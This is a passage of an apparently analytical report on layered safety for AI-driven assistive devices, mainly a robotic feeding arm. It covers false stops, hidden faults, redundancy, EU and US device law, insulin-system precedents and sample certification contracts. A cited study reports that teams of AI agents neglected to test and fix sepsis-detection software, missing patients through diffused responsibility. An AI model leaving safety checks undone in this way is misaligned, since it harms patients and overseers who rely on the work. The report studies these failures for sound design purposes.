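$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$$

That is nearly six bites in a meal of forty. A fourth such layer would raise the figure to 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the three layers could block no more than 1.7%. If all three blocked the same 5% of bites, the total would stay at 5%, or two bites a meal. Layers that use different information are less likely to miss the same failures, but they may also be less likely to make the same false stops, which would raise the total.

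Most stops in daily use are likely to be false, because most bites are safe. Tests that provoke anomalies can hide this. When Park and colleagues tested their anomaly detector, they asked people to push the arm, make loud noises or refuse to open their mouths, and ended up with 39 anomalies in 92 feeding runs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. With that mix of runs, 93% of its alarms would be real, but in a home where one bite in a hundred goes wrong, only 15% would be.

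The value of a new layer depends on what it prevents. Suppose one harmful bite in 1,000 gets past the existing layers, and a new layer would catch half of those but also block 5% of good bites. It would cause about 100 false stops for every harmful bite it prevented. That might be acceptable if the harm is an allergic reaction, but not if it is an unwanted piece of potato.

People who find a check too burdensome can switch it off, work around it or stop using the device. Researchers have done the first two themselves. One team made its anomaly detector less sensitive, and another had the arm ignore its timing sensors over the last 5 centimetres. Trials of a few days can't show how many owners would eventually stop using the arm. A disabled check can also be worse than no check at all, because the designers of the other layers may still be relying on it.

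A device can also cause harm by failing to help. For example, a care robot that can't read the label on a drawer might refuse to fetch an asthma inhaler. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a framework for Amazon's warehouse robots that treats needless stops as a safety problem. The framework lists a needless stop as an unsafe action and "unable to move" as part of a hazard, and it requires that fewer than 2% of safety interventions create a new hazard. In a warehouse, a needless stop mostly causes downtime, which Negri rates as a moderate loss. The rating would need to be higher for an assistive device, because the person it serves bears the loss.

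### More parts, more interactions

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, names two conditions that make a system vulnerable: interactive complexity, which lets failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, which lets them spread before anyone can step in. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant combined four failures that would each have been easy to handle alone, including the failure of a newly installed safety device.

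*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a simpler example from a Michigan reactor. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Software can have the same problem. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA test aircraft that carried two versions of its control system. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, rather than the control software itself.

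Adding a second face camera to the feeding arm requires a program to reconcile the two cameras' estimates. If the program averages them, and a smear of yogurt on the new lens puts that camera's estimate 5 cm off, the fork arrives 2.5 cm from the mouth. The old camera alone would have guided it correctly. The arm is loosely coupled above the plate, where it can wait, but tightly coupled at the user's lips.

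Perrow's theory covers only some accidents. *Accidents, Normal* describes true system accidents as rare and excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger* shuttle, because large, avoidable mistakes caused those disasters.

Leveson adds that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In one accident at a chemical plant in England, every part met its specification. The programmers had been told that after any fault the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

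If a low-battery warning arrived while an assistive arm with the same rule was holding a cup to the user's lips, the arm would freeze with the cup tilted and the water would keep pouring. Leveson concludes that engineers can assess a valve's reliability by itself, but not its safety, because safety depends on the plant around the valve.

Extra checks also take time. In one of Negri's scenarios, 15 people and 8 robots share a space, and every component responds within its own limit, but the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds, which exceeds the 100-millisecond target for a stop command. On a feeding arm moving at 20 cm a second, each further check that delays a stop by 50 milliseconds lets the fork travel another centimetre.

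### Faults that stay hidden

Layers can also hide each other's faults, which Rasmussen calls a "fallacy" of defence in depth in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*. When a plant has several defences and one fails, the staff see no change, so the fault remains until other faults occur too. Drivers in the Paris rush hour, by contrast, see their mistakes at once and correct them.

One layer can hide a fault in another. Suppose the feeding arm's camera slips a little each week. The arm yields when the fork touches the user's lip, and she leans over to take the bite, so meals continue as normal. If the force sensor then fails, the fork arrives in the wrong place and no longer gives way. Safeguards that rarely act are especially hard to judge. The breakaway mount in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* never met enough force to break during the study, so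 a mount that was too strong would have gone unnoticed. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, reports a similar concern that the backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control did so little in normal flight that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster.

Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer. Suppose a force limit fails silently once in 1,000 days on average. If someone tests it every 100 days, each fault lasts about 50 days, so the limit isn't working 5% of the time. Halving the failure rate would reduce that to 2.5%, while testing the original part every morning would reduce it to 0.05%.

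People tend to drop such tests when nothing seems to depend on them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that defences decay under pressure to save money and effort. He traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to savings that several departments made separately. With a feeding arm, a caregiver might skip the morning test because the arm has always passed, while the supplier might schedule fewer service visits because caregivers test the arm every morning. Rasmussen's remedy is to make the safety margin visible. The arm's screen could show the date of the last test and how close the day's highest force came to the limit.

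### Checkers who rely on one another

The attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted efforts to post more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security: common faults, shirking, and riskier behaviour by people who feel protected.

An added layer can introduce a fault that affects more than one layer. For example, a second safety computer could overload a wheelchair's battery and shut down both computers.

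A second checker does net harm only if shirking is severe. Suppose a user checking her food alone misses 10% of allergens. If a caregiver also checks, each may take less care. If their misses are independent, the pair does worse than the user alone only when each misses more than 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. If three-tenths of their misses have a common cause, that threshold falls to 24%. In the simulation with pairs of nurses described earlier, the second nurse added only about half the expected gain, but pairs still caught more errors than individuals.

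A wheelchair that brakes for obstacles might encourage its user to take more risks. If she starts driving through doorways at 1.2 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, each collision has 2.25 times the energy, so the number of collisions must fall by more than 56% to reduce the total collision energy. But she also reaches her destination sooner, which may be why she wanted the assistance.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. An economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* also found that a larger team can be less reliable when its members rely on each other's effort. These models show that such effects are possible but don't measure how often they occur.

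Teams of AI agents provide more direct evidence. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Anthropic's Claude models write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 test patients who had it. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

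Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, find that it was missing patients and fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The table gives their estimates across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
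| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent it was personally responsible didn't either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work.

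Software that caught more sepsis also tended to cost more, because the safety and budget goals conflicted by design. Similarly, a layer with fewer misses often has more false stops. On a second task, recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. The finding also applies only to layers that involve judgement by people or AI agents, since a mechanical force limit can't leave the work to others. On a feeding arm, the supplier of the food recogniser and the supplier of the allergy check might each assume that the other tests sauces. Another reviewer might assume the same, so one person needs to be responsible for the whole question and have the authority to change either part.

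### What the safety records can prove

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his pessimism, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. They rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove hazards, simplify the design, loosen the links between parts and monitor what remains. For the feeding arm, keeping peanuts out of the kitchen and fitting a blunt silicone fork would reduce two hazards without causing any false stops. Negri also uses graded responses instead of a choice between driving on and stopping. If the position of the user's face is uncertain, the arm could slow down, so she would wait a few more seconds instead of missing a bite.

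Aviation and other industries that depend on layering have long safety records, which supports its use, but some of their reliability figures come from calculation. Downer explains that US regulators allow each safety-critical element of an airliner one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous use. No laboratory can test for that long, so engineers multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

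Aviation's accident record is evidence that layered systems can be very safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the layers. Researchers who study "high reliability" organisations cite air traffic control and recommend extensive redundancy. Dulac and colleagues instead attribute air traffic control's safety to loose coupling, since controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes in time. Training and maintenance could also explain part of the record, and airlines don't operate a comparison group of aircraft without backups.

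The critics' cases are just as selective. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident but don't look at plants that had the same conditions but no accident. A list of safety devices that caused harm likewise leaves out the harm they prevented. Three Mile Island supports both sides, because a new safety device failed but the containment held.

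Logs from an assistive device could provide better evidence than an industry's history. They should record how often each layer stopped a harmful action that the other layers had let through, and how often it stopped an action the user wanted. A layer with many false stops and no useful ones is a candidate for removal, unless it guards against something rare and severe. A breakaway fork that never breaks in normal use causes the user almost no inconvenience, so it can stay even if it never prevents any harm.

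### Who may set the limits?

Someone still has to decide how many false stops are acceptable. If a bite has probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and blocking a good bite costs *C*, then blocking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

A user who considers the harm 99 times as bad as a lost bite would want the arm to stop when the risk exceeds 1%. A manufacturer that might be sued over an injury, but not over a lost bite, could give the lost bite a tenth as much weight. It would then set the threshold at about 0.1% and block many bites that the user would have accepted.

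The UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has objected to protection that overrides choice. According to UN Geneva (2014), its guidelines state that disabled people have the same right as others to make decisions, including the right to take risks and make mistakes. Committee member Theresia Degener said that others should help disabled people, including those with cognitive impairments, to decide but should not decide for them, even with their "best interests" in mind.

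Article 12 of the convention, which the International Disability Alliance (2025) reproduces, requires safeguards to respect the person's will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review. The article concerns legal capacity, not robots, and governments disagree about how far it goes, but its conditions suit a feeding arm well. For example, a manufacturer that pays for injuries but not for false stops has a conflict of interest when it sets the threshold.

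Many limits don't override the user's choice. The 1-newton limit near her face stops a push she never asked for. Refusing to serve her toast because she might choke does override her choice if she knows the risk and wants the toast. She should be able to change that limit, with help understanding it if she needs it, and the maker should tell her how each option affects misses and false stops. She has a weaker claim to set limits that protect other people, such as her wheelchair's top speed in a crowd.

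A caregiver might block toast after the user has choked on it. By the convention's standards, the block should cover only the risky food and end on a set date unless someone independent of the caregiver and the manufacturer renews it. It should also be lifted if the user understands the danger and still wants toast.

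## Which laws and standards already require independent checks?

European and American law rarely requires an outsider to check an assistive device layer by layer. Regulators usually classify whole products by risk, and the class determines whether the maker may assess its own product or an outside body or regulator must. Automated insulin dosing in the United States is an exception, because the sensor, dosing software and pump are classified separately.

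In the EU, the rules depend first on what the product is for. Medical-device law covers products that compensate for a disability, so it would cover a feeding arm or powered wheelchair for people with paralysis. A robot that fetches water in a care home may count as ordinary machinery. A medical device that is also machinery must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in medical-device law. Machinery law does not apply to risks that medical-device law covers more specifically.

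### Machines and medical devices in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It provides something close to a certificate for one layer. If a machine relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function, the maker must involve a notified body, which is a government-designated outside assessor. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify each unit.

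When the learning system is built into a machine, this duty covers only that system. If the care robot used a learning system to detect people and stop, a notified body would have to assess the detector. It wouldn't have to assess the language model that plans the robot's visits unless that model also performed a safety function.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the care home clearly qualifies, but one that the maker trained at the factory and then froze may not. The frozen detector could still be on a second list, which includes protective devices that detect people. Makers of products on that list may assess their own work only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the law accepts as evidence of compliance) that cover every relevant requirement. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, no harmonised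 machinery standards address AI yet, so a frozen detector on the second list may need an outside check too. If it is on neither list, its maker assesses it alone, even if it has the same miss rate as a detector that needs an outside check.

The regulation's safety requirements apply no matter who assesses the machine, and most of them concern physical control. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Stop controls must take priority over start controls, and a power failure must not make any machine drop what it is holding. An emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them, so a maker couldn't rely on the switch beside the user's head as the only protection against excess force.

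Some requirements also apply to the authorisation layer. If one control has several functions, as that switch does, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, require confirmation. A machine may start or restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, although a machine in automatic mode may start by itself if this creates no hazard. The Washington arm's auto-continue setting would have to qualify for that exception.

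The same regulation requires the maker to set the limits of safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings if the change could create a hazard. This protects the 1-newton limit near the user's face from a careless adjustment. If a block on toast counts as a safety function, the rule could also prevent the user from lifting it, even though she understands and accepts the risk.

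Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record the decisions of their safety software, and the maker must keep the data for a year. These records could show how often two layers miss the same error. But they are kept only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the rule gives users and researchers no access to them.

Medical-device law (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) has four main classes. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves, while devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need assessment by an independent notified body. Ordinary powered wheelchairs are in class I, and software that drives a device takes that device's class, so a company could apparently add AI steering to a wheelchair without needing an independent assessment. The class of a feeding arm is less clear. Devices that administer substances to the body belong in class IIa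 or higher, but that rule was probably not written with food in mind.

### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed those duties until August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2, 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses.

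It also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, a change that KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as long contentious. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028, so the Regulation will apply without them for about eighteen months. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what these requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

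Makers of medical devices follow the usual device assessment procedure, which also covers the AI requirements, so a notified body can examine the AI and the device together. But AI inside a product counts as high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. A class I wheelchair does not need one, so its AI steering would not trigger the high-risk duties by this route either.

Only AI that is a safety component, or is itself the regulated product, can count as high-risk in this way. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" or convenience, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. An intent layer could be excluded or included, depending on what its errors can do. If a food recogniser mistakes potato for chicken, the user only gets food she didn't want, but mistaking peanut sauce for gravy endangers a user who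 is allergic. A maker who called the recogniser "assistance" would still have to show that none of its errors could hurt anyone.

### A general model inside the device

If the feeding arm's AI is high-risk and uses a large AI company's general-purpose model to recognise food, the AI Act requires the arm's maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The exemption matters for devices like the Washington arm, which uses a pre-trained image model.

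When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should change its system this way. A company could avoid the duty by putting that condition in its terms, and the arm's maker would have to find another system or do without the information.

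Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, from 2028. The audit covers the developer, not a small company that licenses its model for a feeding arm. Even a good audit wouldn't establish how often the model recognises peanut sauce through the arm's camera, in dim light, when following instructions written by the arm's maker. An audit report might still help the maker choose a supplier.

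### Device classes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sorts devices into classes, and its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) describes the main routes to market. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, which requires premarket approval. The FDA can move the device to class II through a process called De Novo if it decides that specific safety requirements, known as special controls, are enough. Later makers can then use a shorter route, the 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker tests the device, and the FDA reviews the evidence.

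Powered wheelchairs are in class II, so the FDA usually reviews a design before sale, while a European maker could assess the same design alone. Simple eating aids are in class I and generally need no review before sale, though a device that relies on fundamentally different technology can lose that exemption. A robotic arm with a camera and a food recogniser may well lose it.

### What the technical standards add

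Laws tend to state goals, and standards describe ways to meet them. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, and its revision extends the scope to service robots. IEC 60601-1 covers medical electrical equipment and requires it to remain safe when any single fault occurs. This test is more useful for a force sensor, which can break, than for a food recogniser, which can mistake one sauce for another even when no part is broken.

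ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a checklist for preventing failures with a common cause. If a design relies on two channels, the designer scores it against this checklist and needs at least 65 points out of 100. Using different technologies or principles in the two channels earns only 20 points, so two identical channels can pass if the design scores well on the other items, such as separating the wiring and resisting electrical interference. This makes sense for relays and wiring, but two copies of one face detector could pass and still miss the same faces.

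IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the beta factor for common-cause failures. It also sets how independent the assessor must be, based on the reliability the maker claims. An independent person may be enough for the lowest level of claimed reliability, while the highest requires an independent organisation. A company that claims modest reliability for its force limiter might therefore be able to use an assessor on its own staff.

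All these methods depend on a list of hazards, and makers have begun to draft such lists with AI. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI draft can narrow what human engineers look for. In the paper's example of a robot for elder care, the AI draft concentrates on collisions and mechanical failures and omits how people with dementia might behave around the robot. Engineers then spend most of their effort checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. Siddique estimates this share at 60 to 70%, but the figure is a modelling assumption, not a measurement. Siddique proposes that people write their own list before seeing the AI's, or work separately and combine the results. An outside assessor who starts from the maker's list could overlook the same hazard, so the maker's and certifier's checks could fail from a common cause.

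### How much credit does a human check earn?

IEC 61511, the safety standard for chemical plants and similar industries, comes closest to giving a numerical answer. Besides the criteria described earlier, its guidance requires each layer of protection to reduce the risk at least tenfold. The guidance lists the typical probability that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm as 0.1, which just meets that requirement, and as 0.5 to 1 for people under stress.

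Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so they reduced the risk by a factor of only about 1.16. The feeding arm's user may be much better at refusing bites she doesn't want, but to receive credit for a tenfold risk reduction, she would have to refuse at least nine in ten. Her decision would also have to be independent of the software, which it isn't if she relies on the software's on-screen label, "chicken with gravy".

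Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), this includes awareness of the system's limits and of automation bias and, where appropriate, the ability to override or stop the system. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

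In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in automated decisions about people, such as benefits decisions. It argued that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach a view that the system hasn't simply shaped. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. A feeding arm that ignored the user's switch during the last few centimetres would fail that condition, even if its screen explained each bite well. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government, so it doesn't bind makers of assistive devices.

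The table shows how the main rules apply to the three layers.

| Rule | Layers it reaches | Who checks | What can remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety functions (from January 2027) | Physical control, and automatic authorisation checks that protect people | Outside body | The rest of the machine, including most of the intent layer |
| Machinery Regulation, products on neither list | All, where they affect health or safety | Maker | Everything, by any outsider before sale |
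| EU medical-device law, most of class I | All, as parts of one device | Maker | Everything, by any outsider before sale |
| EU medical-device law, higher classes | All, as parts of one device | Outside body | Each layer's own miss rate, and how often layers fail together |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in medical devices (from August 2028) | Any layer whose AI could endanger health | Usually the outside body that assesses the device | Unwanted actions that endanger nobody |
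| US class II | All, or one component if it has its own class | Regulator, using the maker's evidence | Hazards that the special controls don't list |
| ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 | Mainly physical control | Maker or an independent assessor | Errors of recognition that no faulty part causes |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | Any layer that claims to reduce a specific risk, including a human response | Plant operator and independent assessors | Assistive devices, which are outside its scope |
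| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | None directly, only the developer of a model inside a layer | Outside auditor | How the model performs in the device |

### Insulin dosing, one device at a time

In an automated insulin system for people with diabetes, a wearable sensor measures glucose, software called a controller uses the readings to calculate doses, and a wearable pump delivers the insulin on the controller's command. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, so an error in any part can be serious. The FDA gave each part its own class II category, starting with the Dexcom G6 sensor in March 2018. Two Tandem products followed, the t:slim X2 pump in February 2019 and the Control-IQ controller in December 2019. T1D Exchange notes that older glucose monitors had been in class III.

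| Part | What its maker must show |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Numerical accuracy against laboratory blood tests, no clinically significant gaps in the data, and safe use by the intended users |
| Controller | Good clinical results in the intended users, specifications for the sensors and pumps it may use, and safe treatment when communication fails |
| Pump | Accurate delivery despite changes in temperature and pressure, timely detection of blockages, and a safe fallback when it loses the controller |

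The sensor has the most exact requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets separate limits for low, middle and high readings. In the middle range, from 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, more than 70% of readings must be within 15% of the blood test and more than 99% within 40%. When the sensor reads below 70, no matching blood test in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. These last two conditions rule out the most dangerous errors, such as mistaking very low glucose for high.

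The percentages include a margin for chance. The maker must calculate a 95% lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for the size of the study, and this bound has to exceed the limit. To demonstrate more than 99% with no errors at all, the number of independent readings *n* must satisfy

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which requires at least 299. Readings from one person tend to err together, so a real study needs more.

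Even a strict limit leaves some risk. If a sensor takes a reading every five minutes and all readings fall in the middle range, it could be more than 40% off nearly three times a day and still meet the 99% limit. Scattered errors may do little harm because the next reading corrects them, but over ten days of wear, that 1% could also be a single 2.4-hour stretch. The order separately requires consistent performance throughout the wear period and limits readings that show glucose rising when it is falling quickly, or the reverse. But the percentages alone don't distinguish scattered errors from one long stretch of them.

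The controller has no comparable numerical limits. The FDA decides case by case whether its clinical performance is appropriate. For the pump, the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the maker to test delivery against its own accuracy specifications and publish the results. The label might report how many doses came within 5% of the commanded amount and how many exceeded it by more than 150%. Publishing these figures, rather than only a pass, lets buyers compare pumps.

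The parts are largely complementary. If the user's glucose is 80 and the sensor reads 112, the controller may calculate a dose for 112 and the pump may deliver it accurately. The pump's accuracy offers no protection, because the pump cannot detect that the reading was wrong.

### How the rules treat the connections

The FDA identified hazards that cannot be attributed to a single component, such as conflicting commands to the insulin pump and untraceable dosing errors. Its orders therefore require the controller and the pump to verify each other's identity and share information such as battery level and error conditions. Each must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range. If the connection is lost, the pump might return to a safe, pre-programmed rate, which is usually better for the user than stopping insulin.

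Both devices must also log commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Before sale, the controller's maker needs a plan for how the companies involved will divide the work of handling complaints, running investigations and reporting harm.

A controller may normally use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared in the matching categories. Its label must also list the specific devices and configurations that work with it, so clearance alone doesn't make a new sensor compatible. The FDA reviews the parts separately, but the controller's maker must still provide clinical evidence of how it performs in use with a sensor and a pump.

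Components cleared separately can still share hardware. FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm as a separate device, but the algorithm runs on the wearable pod that delivers the insulin. A power failure in the pod could therefore stop both the algorithm and the pump. Medtronic's low-glucose algorithm, the subject of FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), has no user interface. The pump or a phone app handles its alerts, so a correct warning can still fail to reach the user.

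### What the recalls reveal

When the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations, wrong commands and lost communication could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported. Recalls have since shown that a fault in one part of such a system can affect the others. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app mainly displayed information and sent requests, but it could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down early and stop delivering insulin. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries.

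A 2023 recall of an Omnipod 5 app involved an error in how the app recorded the user's request. If someone changed a dose and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored the point, so ".5" became 5 units. Five units can be an ordinary dose, so a pump that checks only whether a command is within its limits would deliver it. The feeding arm has the same weakness when its decoder turns "not the peanut sauce" into a valid request for peanut sauce.

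In 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave false low readings, which could lead a person or a controller to withhold insulin. The design had met the FDA's requirements, but the sensors came from a faulty production line. Certifying a design therefore can't ensure that a sensor is safe without checks on each unit that leaves the factory, and the FDA's sensor order requires such controls.

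The precedent applies best to the parts of an assistive device that an assessor can check against an outside measurement. An assessor can test the feeding arm's force limit with a calibrated gauge, and its estimate of where the user's mouth is with a motion-tracking system. The intent layer has no outside measurement equivalent to the laboratory blood test. An insulin controller's glucose target also changes little from hour to hour, while the feeding arm's user may change her mind between bites.

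## What should an independent certificate for one layer require?

Some engineers doubt that a component can have a useful safety certificate of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. Whether a force limiter is safe likewise depends on its surroundings, as with the valve in Leveson's argument. As in the FDA's insulin categories, the certificate could specify those surroundings. Each certificate for the feeding arm would then state how often, at a minimum, a layer does its job if certain conditions are true of the user, the room and the other layers. Only tests of the assembled arm can show whether those conditions all hold at once.

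### The procedure

The assessor first draws the layer's boundary and lists every sensor, program, switch and human decision inside it. If several layers share a part, such as the arm's camera, it goes on each layer's list, marked as shared. The user's press of the switch is part of the authorisation layer because it is one of that layer's checks. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary around the algorithm and leave out the people who use it.

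The assessor and the maker then write the layer contract, which states the layer's assumptions and guarantees. Each guarantee needs two numbers: how often the layer may fail, and how confident the assessor must be that the true rate is no higher. Writing the contract deserves at least as much care as the testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, and none from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

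The certificate should also state the operating conditions in terms that someone can check. Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, give an example for a robot that helps move a patient from bed to wheelchair. The patient must weigh 40 to 120 kg and be able to signal consent, the floor must not be slippery, and the wheelchair must stand within 1.5 metres. Patients in acute pain are excluded. The device should check as many conditions as it can itself. If the feeding arm's certificate covers only good light, for example, the arm needs a light sensor. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes robots whose learned controllers may run only while a monitor confirms that the robot is inside a certified region. A simpler controller takes over when the robot is outside it.

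The assessor chooses tests for each guarantee and sets the pass marks before seeing any results. Misses and false stops should have separate pass marks, and the layer must meet every one, since gentle contact can't make up for failing to detect peanuts. Some qualities depend on judgement, such as whether the user looked distressed. Eide and Holt measure how well assessors agree on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For safety-critical items, the lower 95% bound on agreement must reach 0.80. If it doesn't, the item is removed from the certificate and becomes a rule for the site, such as requiring a carer to be present.

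The certificate should state the measured rates, the test conditions, and any doubts the assessor couldn't resolve. It should separate test results ("the check stopped all 59 planted allergens") from predictions about real use ("the check will protect the user at dinner"), because how well the results support the predictions depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real food. It should also list the changes that would void it and include an expiry date in case such a change goes unnoticed.

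### Sample contracts for the feeding arm

The numbers in these contracts are invented, and a real assessor would set them with users. All rates carry 95% confidence.

| | Intent layer | Authorisation layer | Physical-control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Eye tracker, food recogniser, selection screen; shared camera | Allergy check, face detector, path check, user's decision at the switch; shared camera | Force sensor, limiter, watchdog, motors, brakes, fork, stop circuit |
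| Assumes | Tracker calibrated today; every food on the plate is on the recogniser's list | Allergy list is current; camera alignment checked before the meal | Approved fork; force sensor tested this morning |
| Guarantees | For each user, passes on the item she chose in at least 98% of selections; when it reports 90% confidence or more, it is right at least 90% of the time | Stops at least 95% of bites with a listed allergen; never starts towards her face without her current consent; permission covers one bite and lapses if her head moves 2 cm or 2 seconds pass before the arm starts | After force near the face passes 1 N, stops within 100 ms and never exceeds 5 N; after a power cut, the fork moves no more than 1 cm |
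| False stops | Asks again in at most 5% of selections | Blocks at most 2% of safe, wanted bites | Halts at most 1% of normal bites |
| Operating conditions | Adults who can hold their gaze for one second; indoor light | The same users; meals of up to 60 minutes; solid food | Any user; arm fixed to a stationary wheelchair or table |
| Voided by | New recogniser, tracker or screen layout | New detector, camera position or wording of prompts | New fork, motor software or force sensor |

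The physical-control contract does not assume that the request or the permission was right, so its guarantee holds even if either was wrong. A "never" guarantee also needs different evidence from an "at least 95%" guarantee, because no number of trials can establish "never". For consent, the assessor would have to examine the design and confirm that no command can bypass the consent layer and reach the motors.

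### Evidence for each layer

**Intent.** The test users should have the impairments and input devices that the contract names, and the developers should never have used these users' data. Each user should eat on several days and at different times, because signals drift and people tire. A separate record of the user's choice serves as the reference, as in the tests of intent fidelity described earlier.

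The 98% requirement applies to each user, because a layer could meet it on average while hardly working for one person. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 149 selections with no errors, or 236 with one error. At forty bites a meal, that is about four meals per user, or six with one error. For calibration, the assessor checks both the average error and the error in the worst confidence group above the level at which the arm acts.

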